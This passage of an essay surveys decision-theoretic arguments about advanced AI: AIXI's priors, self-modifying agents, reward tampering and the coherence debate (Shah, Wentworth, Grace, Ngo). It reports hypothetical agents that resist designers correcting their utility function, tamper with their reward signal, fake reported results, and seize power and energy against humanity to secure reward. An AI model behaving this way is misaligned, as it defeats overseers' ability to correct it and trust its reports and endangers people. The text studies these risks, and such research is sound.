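where the sum runs over the environments ν, V_ν(π) is the reward that π can expect to collect in ν, and K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes ν. An environment with a 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program gets about a millionth. This is the expected utility formula again, with policies as acts, environments as states and reward as utility. The weights are AIXI's prior, meaning its credences before it has observed anything. As observations come in, it shifts weight towards the environments that predicted them.

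Later rewards usually count for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by a discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts 37% as much as an immediate one. Values of γ closer to 1 mean a longer horizon.

AIXI surveys every possible policy, a task Savage had called ridiculous. No program can reliably compute AIXI's choices, even with unlimited time, because some of the programs in the sum run forever without producing their next observation, and no general procedure can identify them.

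Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which is Wald's "undominated" applied to policies and environments instead of rules and states. Leike and Hutter showed that every other policy is also undominated when all computable environments are considered, so avoiding dominated policies rules out nothing. This is because, for any two policies, some computable environment gives the first full reward from the moment they diverge and gives the second none.

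AIXI also gets the highest possible score on a measure of intelligence that averages an agent's reward across environments, weighted by the prior. But the prior depends on the lengths of programs, which vary with the programming language, so there are many possible priors. For an agent that only predicts, the choice of language matters little, because changing it adds at most a fixed number of errors. Leike and Hutter found no such limit for an agent that acts.

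Their main example is a "dogmatic" prior. Given any computable policy, such as doing nothing, this prior puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. An agent that never departs never sees evidence against this belief. In one version, the agent remains 91% sure of the punishment however long it lives, so it can expect at most 9% of the maximum reward from departing. As long as it expects more than 10% from the policy, it keeps following it.

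This agent fully qualifies as an expected utility maximizer, with probabilities like those Sunehag and Hutter derive from complete preferences. It can score close to the minimum when tested with an ordinary prior, while an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum when tested with the dogmatic prior. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence.

They called their bad priors unnatural, which is fair, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. With extra exploration, a learner called BayesExp eventually does almost as well as possible on average, whatever its prior. But it must take actions that it expects to lose a great deal of reward or to be extremely dangerous. It could even meet the standard by entering a trap it can't leave, because the best reward available there is easy to get, however low.

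In theory, a program with finite computation can score almost as well as AIXI. It can store AIXI's actions for the first k steps in a table and act arbitrarily afterwards, and with discounting its score approaches AIXI's as k grows. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, 459 steps are enough to come within one percentage point of AIXI's score. But even with only two possible observations per step, the table needs more than 10^138 entries, and someone would have to know AIXI's choices to fill it in. Practical approximations have no such guarantee. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a prior that prevents AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI, from taking any action.

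### Whether an ideal agent protects its goals

AIXI is separate from its environment and interacts with it only through actions and observations. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts such an agent with one that is part of the world and has to deal with threats from within itself. *The Problem with AIXI* argues that this separation is a worse flaw than the fact that AIXI can't be computed, because a computable approximation would still be a physical object that its surroundings could damage or change.

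Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring began to remove the boundary between agent and environment in *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (2011), where AIXI-like agents could rewrite their own code. According to their companion paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, one result was that an agent could make itself unable to pursue its utility function, and was mortal in that sense. The companion paper also let the environment rewrite the agent. But the agent's code still ran on an infinitely fast computer outside the world, so its thinking took no time.

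Orseau and Ring dropped more of the idealization a year later. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), they defined a measure of intelligence for agents that the environment itself computes, within limits of time and space. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), they let the environment alter an agent's memory and found cases in which only truly random behaviour is optimal. The familiar result that a standard expected utility maximizer never needs to randomize therefore fails once memory is unreliable.

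Hibbard gave the first proof of Omohundro's claim that rational agents protect their goals, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). He showed that an agent that modifies itself only if it strictly gains by doing so will never choose to change its utility function. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues removed that restriction and found that whether an agent changes its utility function depends on how it evaluates its future.

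Their example is a chess program that earns reward for winning and discovers a bug. By typing a command instead of a move, it can replace its utility function with one that gives every situation the maximum score of 1. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that the program expects an average of 0.6 per move from honest play. After the change it would no longer care about chess, and its play would earn only 0.1 per move by the old standard. Whether it types the command depends on which of three kinds of agent it is:

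| Agent | How it evaluates the change | Value of not changing | Value of changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | by the utility function it will have afterwards | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | by its present function, assuming it will go on playing as before | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | by its present function, allowing for how it will play afterwards | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent changes its utility function. The ignorant agent is indifferent to such changes, so it may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent leaves its utility function alone, and Everitt and colleagues proved that any changes it does make are harmless by its original standard. The drive to preserve goals that Omohundro described therefore depends on two conditions he had not stated as premises. The agent must foresee how a change would affect its later behaviour and judge the result by its current goals. All three agents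 optimize perfectly, but only the realistic agent meets both conditions, so intelligence alone does not guarantee them.

The theorem is somewhat reassuring for a designer worried about an agent drifting from its purpose. But the realistic agent also resists its designers if they got the utility function wrong and want to correct it. And the theorem covers only the utility function, so the agent could still tamper with the chess program to make it report wins that never happened.

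Perfect optimization turns out to be essential. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied an agent whose plan, judged at the start, falls short of the best possible discounted reward by at most a small amount ε. If the agent can modify itself, then by step t its expected future reward may have fallen by as much as

min( ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1−γ) )

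compared with keeping its original policy. The second term is simply all the reward there is to lose. The first grows exponentially because of discounting. A loss at step t counts for only γ^(t−1) of its size at the start, so an agent that overlooks a loss of ε now may overlook a far larger one later.

For example, let γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, which makes the most reward available 100. The agent might replace itself with a successor that plays perfectly for 917 steps and as badly as possible from then on. Discounted to the start, the loss is 0.99^917 × 100, or just under 0.01, so the agent may accept it. An agent that couldn't change itself, and stayed within the same margin of error at every step, would still choose well at step 918, but the successor has no reason to. With heavier discounting, the bad play can begin sooner. At γ = 0.9, 66 good steps are enough to bring the discounted loss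 below 0.01.

If the agent optimizes perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function, model of the world or discount factor, the possible loss doesn't grow with time, because the agent never chooses a successor that it judges to be worse. The loss can still be large. With γ = 0.99 and beliefs that are off by 0.1 percentage points at every step, the bound on the loss is about 18 out of 100.

When computation is limited, the theorem still bounds the possible loss over a fixed number of steps, and that bound grows in proportion to ε until it reaches the ceiling. The theorem fails as a guarantee about the indefinite future, because for any error above zero there is a time after which it guarantees nothing. These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues did not claim that a typical agent would deteriorate this way. Their agent can rewrite itself completely at any moment, with nobody there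 to correct it. It also doesn't know how error-prone it is, and they suggested that an agent that did might be more reluctant to modify itself.

An agent might try to avoid bad changes to itself by requiring a proof that each one is safe. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) explained why this is hard in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*. An agent that can reason too freely about itself becomes inconsistent and may approve obviously bad changes, while one whose reasoning is too restricted can't approve obviously good ones. This difficulty comes from the logic of self-reference, so a faster computer does not remove it.

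### Whether it seizes control of its reward

In their companion paper, Ring and Orseau studied agents that can tamper with the source of their reward. They imagined a "delusion box", a device that every observation passes through and that the agent can program. An agent that seeks reward can set the box to show it a reward of 1 forever. It will do this, at the latest, once its credence that such a box exists exceeds 1/(2 − r), where r is the average reward it expects without using the box. For an agent that expects 0.5, the threshold is two-thirds. Agents built to reach a goal or to predict their observations also use the box. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has no lasting reason to use it, since it can learn little from a signal it wrote itself.

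Ring and Orseau then let the environment replace the agent's program with a simpleton program that earns nothing. In this special case, an agent that seeks reward has the same best strategy as one that seeks only to keep its own code intact. They called these results "statements" supported by "arguments" because not all had full proofs.

An agent with limited computation is less likely to use the box but may still do so, because deciding to use it takes almost no calculation once the agent has found it and knows how it works. The exact match with a survival agent depends more on unlimited computation. That argument assumes that an optimal agent always receives full reward, so it fails for an agent that sometimes doesn't.

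*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) later examined when tampering serves a reinforcement learner's goals and which designs avoid it. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, 2022) made the best-known case for expecting tampering. Cohen and Hutter explained that paper's central example to general readers in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation.

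In the example, a magic box displays a number from 0 to 1 that truly measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. The agent's experience fits two hypotheses equally well: that reward equals the number on the box, and that reward equals the number the camera reads. To test them, the agent can hold a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper. From then on, the agent has reason to keep a 1 in front of the camera forever, and to use all available energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and people.

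The argument rests on six assumptions. In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen went through them in order:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would. Cohen compared it to a player who meets a series of unfamiliar video games and has to work out in each one what scores points.
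2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information. If it can test two plausible hypotheses cheaply and has a long future ahead, it will.
3. It doesn't start with an overwhelming bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended. Cohen thought this false of a chess program, for which "I get reward when I win" is far simpler than a theory about a computer on planet Earth.
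4. Experiments cost it relatively little.
5. An agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably gain enough power to secure its reward permanently.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent is likely to beat a weaker one in a contest that it is possible to win. Here the weaker one is humanity, which wants some of the energy for growing food.

The first, second and sixth assumptions concern the agent's ability to learn and plan. None of them requires unlimited computation, but together they require a lot, though Cohen didn't say how much. He thought it possible, though not particularly likely, that agents this capable were 80 years away. The third assumption concerns the agent's prior, and Leike and Hutter's results show how much can depend on it, while the fifth concerns the world.

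The fourth depends on the agent's horizon, as do many results about power-seeking. If a test uses up 2 units of reward and improves later rewards by 0.1 a step, only an agent that cares about more than 20 further steps gains by running it. Cohen agreed that a sufficiently short-sighted agent should not behave as the paper describes.

The interviewer asked whether somewhat less advanced agents might cause smaller disasters. Cohen doubted it, because an agent that tampers with its reward but can't take over the world will be caught and switched off, which makes tampering a poor way to earn reward in the long run. By his account, the conclusion fails below a certain level of ability. The earlier steps depend less sharply on ability, because an agent far too weak to take over the world could still learn that its reward follows the camera. Cohen's reply also covers only agents that plan well enough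 to know their own limits. A moderately capable agent might misjudge its chances of being caught and tamper anyway.

The paper's conclusion is conditional, and accounts for the public kept the condition but shortened it. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* gives the conclusion about energy "subject to two assumptions", probably the fifth and sixth, because Cohen and Hutter's article introduces those two at the same point. Their article opens by saying that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner would likely be incompatible with human survival, and introduces "a handful of plausible assumptions" later. It presents the first four mostly as things the agent "should" realize or do, and concedes that they may start to feel like a lot.

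The number of assumptions matters even if each one is plausible. If all six were independent and each had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that they all held would be 53%. They aren't independent, since an agent good enough to satisfy the sixth probably satisfies the first, so the true figure could be higher. But a reader who has heard of only two assumptions can't make this estimate. The list is also useful because violating any one of the assumptions might avoid the danger. Cohen and Hutter invited researchers to design agents that do this, and suggested banning agents that plan over the long term with extensive computation in environments that include people.

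### Whether trained systems aim at reward

One objection applies however much computation the agent has. In the post *Reward is not the optimization target*, the researcher Alex Turner argued that reward shapes a system during training but doesn't necessarily become something the system wants. The interviewer compared this to breeding dogs. If a breeder keeps choosing the dogs that perform best at a task, their descendants will be good at it, but they don't need to know or care about the selection. Similarly, a system trained with reward might have no interest in cameras or boxes.

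Cohen first answered by restating his argument without the word "reward". A player who has to succeed at one unfamiliar game after another must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be doing. It can also interfere with that observation, and the argument depends only on these two facts. Cohen also thought it implausible that a system could become far better than any person at maximizing reward without trying to. For narrow tasks, he accepted the critics' description. He thought their statement that a chess program just wants to win meant the same as his own statement that it believes its reward comes from winning. But he argued that such an outcome requires an enormous built-in bias towards the intended goal, which would violate his third assumption.

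This is a good answer for agents that keep learning their goals from a signal while they work, but a weaker one for systems that receive reward only during training. Cohen observed that ChatGPT's users could not enter rewards as they went along. Such a system may have picked up an aim in training that is unrelated to any signal it could later seize. Whether it has depends on how training works, and none of the six assumptions settles that.

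A more recent argument doesn't depend on the agent wanting its reward signal. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) starts from the premise that human preferences are too complex to write down, so AI systems pursue objectives that are at least slightly wrong. The paper grants that most known cases of systems exploiting such errors are benign, and that changing the objective usually fixes the problem. But it argues that pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes tends to end in catastrophe "when capabilities are sufficiently advanced". Like Cohen's, this conclusion is about agents above some level of ability, so the harmless cases seen so far don't contradict it.

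## Does avoiding exploitation make an AI an expected utility maximizer? The debate from 2013

All the agents in those proofs start out with a utility function, a reward signal or some other fixed objective. Omohundro and Yudkowsky wanted to show that an advanced AI would end up with the equivalent of a utility function however people built it, because rivals could exploit it otherwise. Critics began to take that argument apart in 2013, and ten years later Bales set it out as three premises:

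1. **Exploitability.** For each of the four axioms (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity), an agent that violates it would accept a series of trades that leaves it with a guaranteed loss.
2. **Avoidance.** Advanced AI will not be exploitable in this way.
3. **Informativeness.** Knowing that an AI acts as if it maximizes expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

If exploitability and avoidance are both true, advanced AI satisfies all four axioms and so, by the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, is an expected utility maximizer. This conclusion doesn't depend on informativeness, but it would be useless without it. Bales was interested in prediction, so he took "prefers X to Y" to mean only that the AI would choose X over Y, whatever goes on inside it. He concluded that all three premises fail as stated, and then asked what might replace them.

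### A penny to avoid a small risk

The argument from exploitability fails for continuity, the axiom that a small enough chance of any outcome can be outweighed. Bales found no money pump that works against agents who violate this axiom, drawing on a 2022 book about money pumps by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson.

The nearest thing to one works as follows. Take again the agent that prefers a month's holiday (A) to a bicycle (B) but won't risk death (C) for it at any odds, so that B ≻ pA + (1−p)C for every p below 1. Now assume that its preferences are finely graded, so that there is something slightly worse than A that it still prefers to B. Call this A⁻, and let it be the holiday minus a penny. Since A⁻ ≻ B, and B is better than every such gamble, transitivity gives

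A⁻ ≻ pA + (1−p)C for every p below 1.

Suppose the agent already faces a gamble with a 90% chance of the holiday and a 10% chance of death. It will pay a penny to have the holiday for certain, and it will pay the same penny if the risk of death is 1%, 0.1% or one in a billion. At 10%, agents like this one pay 10p on average for each death they avert. At 0.1% they pay £10, and at one in a billion they pay £10 million. An expected utility maximizer would stop paying once the risk was small enough. If it valued a penny at a millionth of the difference between the holiday and death, it would stop when the risk fell below one in a million.

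This isn't a sure loss, though. An agent that pays a penny to remove a 0.1% risk of death is a penny worse off in 999 cases out of 1,000, but in the remaining case the payment saves its life. The agent wanted the risk removed and was happy to pay a penny for that.

Bales considered three ways to repair the premise. One is to assume that advanced AI will avoid this pattern of payment as well as sure losses. He was sceptical, because an AI could have the pattern for a good reason. If it counts suffering in proportion to the number of people who suffer, it might treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and pay a fixed price to remove any chance of it. Such an AI would not be easy to swindle either. Someone who promises it infinite value in return for £100 has to convince it that paying them is the best way to pursue infinite value with £100, even though they may well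 be lying.

Another repair is to drop continuity. Hausner's ranked lists of numbers already describe agents without it, and later mathematicians have produced models that drop completeness too. But these models allow many more kinds of preference, so they predict less. The remaining option is to keep continuity but treat it as a simplifying assumption that no exploitation argument supports. Bales thought this option worth taking seriously, and for most purposes the assumption probably does little harm. However, it could mislead in one case that matters for safety, when a designer wants an AI never to risk a certain outcome, whatever the reward, because such an AI would violate continuity.

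### Whether the repairs are worth the cost

Omohundro argued that an AI would avoid exploitation because it would find and remove its own weaknesses. Bales was unsure that AI systems would rewrite themselves and looked instead at how developers build them. Developers work to make their systems capable, keep the ones that perform best, and increasingly use AI to improve AI. If exploitable preferences make a system less capable, this work should tend to remove those preferences.

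Bostrom had already remarked in 2012 that an agent with inconsistent beliefs loses little if it never meets a clever bookmaker. In 2013, while assessing famous predictions about AI, Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh extended this objection to inconsistent preferences and raised further objections. They divided Omohundro's thesis into a weak claim, that an AI could develop the drives he described, and a strong claim, that it very likely would. They considered the weak claim nearly certain but thought the strong claim depended on assumptions for which Omohundro had given little evidence.

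One reason was that working out the expected utility of every action takes too much computation for any real machine, as Omohundro had said, so an AI can get only part of the benefit of becoming rational. They also pointed out that being exploitable in theory is different from being exploited much in practice. People buy extended warranties they don't need, but they rarely lose money to the same trick again and again. An AI that was equally good at limiting its losses would be under little pressure to change. An agent that isn't yet a maximizer has no reason to find those small losses intolerable, as a maximizer would.

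Their most original objection was that becoming an expected utility maximizer could itself be dangerous from the agent's point of view. A maximizer will sacrifice anything left out of its utility function for the smallest gain in what the function includes. An agent that doesn't fully understand its own values might therefore refuse to turn them into a utility function, for fear of leaving out something it could never get back.

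Armstrong and his colleagues also offered humans as counterexamples, since many people make no effort to become more rational and some give up mental sharpness for pleasure. This is weaker evidence because, as one reader replied, an agent that wants pleasure and treats rationality as a means to it will make that trade.

They repeated an error that their critique could have exposed. They described the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as showing that any decision process other than expected utility maximization "will be exploitable by other agents or by the environments". But the agent that pays a penny to avoid a tiny risk of death is not an expected utility maximizer and suffers no sure loss. By 2013 the short version of the theorem was so familiar that even sceptics of the argument accepted it and looked for weaknesses elsewhere.

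Bales added evidence from institutions. Suppose a company's board has to choose among three plans. Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, Alice ranks them Z, X, Y, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Each director's preferences are consistent, but the board's are circular if it decides by majority vote. In theory, a consultant could charge it a fee for each change of plan and lead it back to where it started. Yet many companies decide this way despite fierce competition. Democracies can have the same problem over time, since one government may prefer X to Y, the next Y to Z and the one after that Z to X. Bales called these examples "handwavey", and they prove little about machines. A board can also limit the damage by declining to reopen a question, though its preferences remain inconsistent. This still counts against the argument from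 avoiding exploitation, because it shows that a successful decision maker can manage its inconsistencies without removing them.

More intelligence might even make the axioms harder to satisfy. An agent that notices finer distinctions has more preferences to keep consistent, and some psychologists have reported that many animals come closer to obeying the axioms than people do. Researchers have since tested this directly in trained AI models.

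Bales then compared the benefits of satisfying the axioms with the drawbacks. To exploit an AI with circular preferences about a rare mineral, someone has to know about those preferences, want to exploit them and have some of the mineral. Anyone that determined has other methods available. Fraudsters use false information, employers use economic power and states use threats, all of which work on victims with consistent preferences. An exploiter who could read an AI's source code might find its inconsistencies more easily, a possibility that Bales raised but did not explore. Events can also move an agent through a cycle of its preferences without an exploiter, but that gives it a reason to fix only the inconsistencies that its circumstances are likely to expose.

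The drawbacks of consistency are more certain. Effort spent on it could have gone into making the AI better at something else, such as understanding the stock market, which might protect its money better. Computation is also a problem, and some cognitive scientists have argued that an AI can't avoid it by merely acting as if it maximizes expected utility, because any method that always produced the right choices would have to solve the same intractable problem. Bales thought this went too far as an objection to the whole argument, because an AI can describe the world more coarsely or settle for an approximation. But coarse descriptions leave out detail that may matter, and good approximations still take computing power.

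An AI with circular preferences also faces a difficulty when it designs its successor. Say the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. To give its successor consistent preferences, it must drop or reverse one of these. If the successor prefers A to C, it will pay to exchange C for A, which the original AI considers a change for the worse. This is a problem for Omohundro's idea that an AI would want to repair itself, because every possible repair goes against something the AI currently prefers. The AI may still want to make one if it is losing enough by trading in circles.

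Bales concluded that the disadvantages of complete consistency probably outweigh the advantages. The only part of the avoidance argument he kept was that the effort put into an advanced AI will push it closer to consistency, mainly in situations that it encounters often or where exploitation is a serious risk.

### Coherence as people would see it

Yudkowsky had already claimed less than complete consistency. He argued on Arbital in 2015 that a sufficiently optimized agent will *appear* coherent to people. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who went on to criticize the argument, restated the reasoning fairly in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (Shah 2018). In his version, if people could notice an inconsistency in an agent much more intelligent than they are, the agent could notice it too. The agent would either fix the inconsistency or decide that fixing it isn't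 worth the trouble, and in the second case people won't find any inconsistency they can exploit.

This version avoids most of the objections about the resources that maximizing requires. The AI needn't compare every plan, and it can have any number of flaws as long as people can't exploit them. Bales granted that an AI might well behave like a maximizer in most of its dealings with people, since that would give it much of the protection from exploitation while using fewer resources.

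An AI might notice a flaw in its preferences and still not remove it. If its preferences are circular, it might see the circle as clearly as we do but object to every way of breaking it. It might also tolerate a flaw that people could see and exploit, if the losses were small, as large companies tolerate some shoplifting. And even an AI that trades in circles can look coherent to an observer who doesn't know what it is trying to do.

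### Why any behaviour maximizes something

Bales's example is an agent that starts with an apple. It pays a penny to swap the apple for a banana, a penny to swap the banana for a carrot, and a penny to swap the carrot for an apple. It looks like the victim of a money pump. But suppose that what it values is having particular items at particular times:

| Item held | Utility at time 1 | Utility at time 2 | Utility at time 3 |
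|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Banana | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Carrot | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If each penny is worth 0.01 and the agent refuses the first trade, it holds an apple throughout and gets a total of 1. If it stops after the banana, it gets 0.99, and if it stops after the carrot, it gets 1.98. Making all three trades gives it 3 − 0.03 = 2.97, the most it can get. With these utilities, the agent has no circular preferences and has wasted nothing. Similarly, someone who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home ends up where they started with less money, but they haven't been exploited.

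Armstrong and his colleagues had made the general point in 2013: some utility function, perhaps a very complicated one, fits any sequence of decisions, so it tells us nothing to say that an agent maximizes expected utility. Shah made it the centre of the debate five years later. He used a simple construction, which he noted was not new. Let h be everything that has happened so far, and let

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent's policy takes action a after h, and 0 otherwise.

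An agent that follows its policy gets 1 at every step, and no agent can get more. So whatever the policy is, it maximizes this function.

The formula needs one correction, supplied by someone who had used the same construction in an earlier paper. Suppose the policy is to switch off at the first step. An agent that follows it earns 1 and stops, but an agent that disobeys once and then does what the policy prescribes for the next 100 steps earns 100. The construction therefore has to either assume that the agent never stops or give no reward after the first disobedience. With either change, it works for every policy.

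Shah applied it to a robot that only twitches, an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A", and an agent that follows a randomly generated list of instructions. All three maximize expected utility for some utility function. Nobody can exploit them, because they don't want anything, in the ordinary sense, that a trader could take away. The twitching robot could even be intelligent, with an excellent model of the world that has no influence on its movements. Shah agreed that nobody would build such a thing, but the coherence argument was supposed to work without assumptions about what engineers would build.

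He objected to the inference from "this AI is extremely intelligent" to "this AI pursues goals". Omohundro's chess robot example doesn't depend on that inference, because the robot has a goal from the start and its drives follow from that goal. A twitching robot maximizes a utility function just as a chess robot does, but it has no use for more computers.

The same distinction matters for the worry that a slightly wrong utility function could be disastrous. If a function assigns 1 to acceptable histories of the world and 0 to the rest, wrongly assigning 1 to a single history in which somebody stubs a toe is a harmless error. The worry makes sense when a function gets a broad concept wrong, such as what people care about, and an AI pursues that function across many situations.

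Shah later added an argument that explains why the theorem contributes so little. In a universe without chance, an AI that could predict everything would have no gambles to choose among, so continuity and independence would have nothing to apply to. Completeness and transitivity would still apply, but they require only a ranking of outcomes. If AI would be dangerous in our universe, it would presumably be dangerous in that one too. The danger must then come from which outcomes the AI ranks highest, and the axioms do not restrict that.

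How much the theorem rules out depends on what counts as an outcome. It rules out a good deal of behavior, including the fruit trader's, if outcomes are snapshots of the world at one moment, but almost nothing we could observe if they are entire histories of the world. An AI need not care only about snapshots, and people don't. For example, the parent who wants to toss a fair coin for the car cares about how the child came to have it.

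The AI researcher Richard Ngo examined the dispute in 2019 and concluded that Shah was broadly right, though he thought the issue was more complicated than Shah had made it. He added that once an argument relies on facts about the goals an AI will probably have, putting it in terms of coherence doesn't help much. Katja Grace, who disagrees with Shah, notes in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) that Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, made a related argument in 2019.

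Even knowing an AI's utility function may not be enough to predict its behavior. A reader of Shah's essay observed that chess programs had become far stronger than any human player without ever trying to shut down other programs on the computer to get more memory. They seem to pursue winning as fully as Omohundro's robot does, but their option set contains only chess moves. Another reader replied that a chess program could still learn to shut down other programs, because some operating systems close programs when memory runs out. If the chess program learned how to direct its own search, it might learn to use a great deal of memory early in the game because it played better once the system had closed other programs, even if it had no information that those programs existed. Nobody has shown that a chess program does this, but in this example the prediction depends on how the computer manages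 its memory, which the utility function doesn't describe.

### Resources as a yardstick

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, thought the slogan "all behaviour maximizes some utility function" was "wildly misleading". In a review of Yudkowsky's essay, he argued that critics had missed a safeguard in its examples. Each involves a resource, such as money, and what the agent gives up shows what it prefers. If it gives up some of the resource to get from Y to X, it prefers X to Y. If it could have reached the same outcome with less of the resource in every possible case, it has wasted some and isn't a maximizer.

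The fruit trader fails by that standard because it ends with an apple, as it began, but has three pennies fewer. Treating an apple at time 3 as different from an apple at time 1 no longer excuses the trader, because the observer has fixed in advance what counts as outcomes and resources spent. The agent needn't value the resource for its own sake. The hospital administrator in Yudkowsky's essay, for example, cares about money only because it saves lives. Wentworth expected the approach to work even for bacteria, which have to use energy efficiently to survive.

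Shah accepted this but said that it added assumptions. There must be resources, the agent must have no preferences about how they are used, and it must care about other things that it can use them to affect. He agreed that, with those assumptions, we can learn something from the theorems about what an agent will do. But he objected that presentations of the argument relied on the assumptions without stating them, which made the danger of AI seem to follow from a few axioms that hardly anyone could dispute. The two ended up close to agreement. It is often obvious what the resources are for a particular system, such as a bacterium or a trading program, but someone who knows only that a system is intelligent can't identify them.

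Wentworth also thought that critics should look beyond the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem to those of Wald and Savage. He summarized this family of theorems as showing that any system either acts like an expected utility maximizer or throws away resources. Shah hadn't studied the formal statements of the other theorems, but he was about 98% confident that none of them would change his objection. Wald's and Savage's theorems both assume an agent that already cares about outcomes in an orderly way, so Shah was right about those two, and Wentworth overstated what they prove.

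Wentworth openly acknowledged gaps in the theory, the most damaging of which concerns financial markets, the standard example of a system that avoids waste. Economists can prove that an idealized market wastes nothing, but also that, in general, no single expected utility maximizer would behave as the market does. Wentworth attributed this to the market's internal state. Its choices depend on which traders hold what, and the theorems don't account for that. So a system can avoid waste without being an expected utility maximizer, contrary to the short version of the theorem.

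He also mentioned that a bookmaker with private information will change the odds for reasons an outsider can't see, without wasting anything. He also said that betting arguments are better at showing that an agent's beliefs should fit together at one moment than at showing how those beliefs should change when it learns something.

Wentworth based his case on many different results rather than one theorem. He argued that they point towards expected utility, which suggests a deeper theorem that nobody has found yet. That is a reasonable guess and a good reason to do more research. But the results are less independent than they look. Several of them assume complete preferences from the start, so their agreement on completeness is not evidence for it.

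### A force towards coherence

Grace, who works at the research group AI Impacts, thought that Shah's result was correct but that readers had drawn the wrong lesson from it. She first objected that although Shah had shown that coherence doesn't make any behaviour impossible, it could still make some behaviour much more likely. A twitching robot may be logically compatible with expected utility theory and yet be a very rare result of any process that makes agents more consistent.

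Grace's second objection was that an agent isn't coherent just because an observer can find a utility function that fits its behaviour. She saw coherence as a relation between what an agent does and the preferences and beliefs it actually has. She imagined an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It accepts an upgrade to $7 that adds morning classes, then takes $1 off in return for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the original $5 would have bought. The program may want exactly this sequence of deals, but if it wants the user to have a good membership and keep their money, it has made a mistake by its own standards and has a reason to change.

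Grace used an example of two couples sitting in parked cars to show that internal preferences can be real even when behaviour doesn't reveal them. One couple is enjoying a chat. The other is stuck because they disagree about whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but only the second is likely to drive off, once the couple settles their disagreement.

Grace expected pressure towards coherence to come from the agent itself, its builders, and competition with more coherent rivals. She also expected this pressure to make agents more goal-directed in the everyday sense. An agent that removes an inconsistency will usually end up much as it was, but less wasteful. If it used to treat a red ball as worth anything from ten to fifteen blue ones, it will probably settle on about twelve. It is unlikely to develop a strong preference for one particular sequence of red and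 blue balls. And an agent that stops working against itself gets more done, like a company that stops hiring chief executives who reverse all their predecessors' policies.

The example of the balls assumes that the agent is truly indifferent at both prices. Such an agent will buy a red ball for fifteen blue ones, sell it for ten and lose five blue balls. If the agent instead has a preferential gap between ten and fifteen, it may not be making any mistake, and it is less clear why it should settle on a single price.

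Grace was also unsure that an incoherent agent should want to reform by its own standards. An agent might be indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It will then trade $2 for an apple and the apple for $1, which leaves it a dollar poorer. But it didn't mind either trade, so by its own standards it is no worse off. One could object that it should mind losing a dollar, but that relies on one of its preferences and ignores the two that led to the loss. It is easier to argue that outside pressure would push the agent toward coherence, because its owners do mind losing the dollar and can retrain or replace it.

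The reference page that she wrote soon afterwards, AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), lists what it would take for an agent to reform itself. It has to be able to detect the inconsistency. The likely losses have to be large enough to make it a priority. The agent has to respond to those losses by becoming more consistent, instead of deciding that losing money must be fine because it approved of every trade. And it has to be able to change its own preferences. The page allows that the force may be so weak that it often makes no difference. Human beings still fail Allais's test after hundreds of thousands of years, though a well-designed machine might change much faster. (Like the critique of 2013, AI Impacts overstates the mathematics: according to the page, coherence arguments imply that anyone who avoids all predictable losses must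 be maximizing expected utility.)

Ngo thought that Grace had answered the wrong question. In a comment on Grace's essay, he said he didn't dispute that agents with weak goals have a reason to become expected utility maximizers, but he didn't know what the claim meant for a real agent and didn't think anyone else did. He compared utility to the "health points" of a video game character, who dies when they reach zero. Health points have some connection with real health, and one could prove theorems about them, but a doctor trying to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would learn nothing about cells or metabolism. Another commenter replied that a scoring system that told doctors whom to treat first would be a great advance, even if it left "damage" undefined. Ngo agreed that it could be useful for that purpose, but he worried about people who use utilities to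 reason about how an AI works inside, which he thought required talking about concepts, desires and instincts.

Ngo's objection most weakens Grace's second point, which depends on what an agent "really" prefers. In the gym example, Grace tells us what the agent prefers. For a trained neural network, somebody would have to find out, and she conceded that it isn't clear when something inside a system should count as a preference. Her point about probability doesn't depend on this, because developers can reject systems that waste money without a theory of the systems' preferences.

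### The argument that survives

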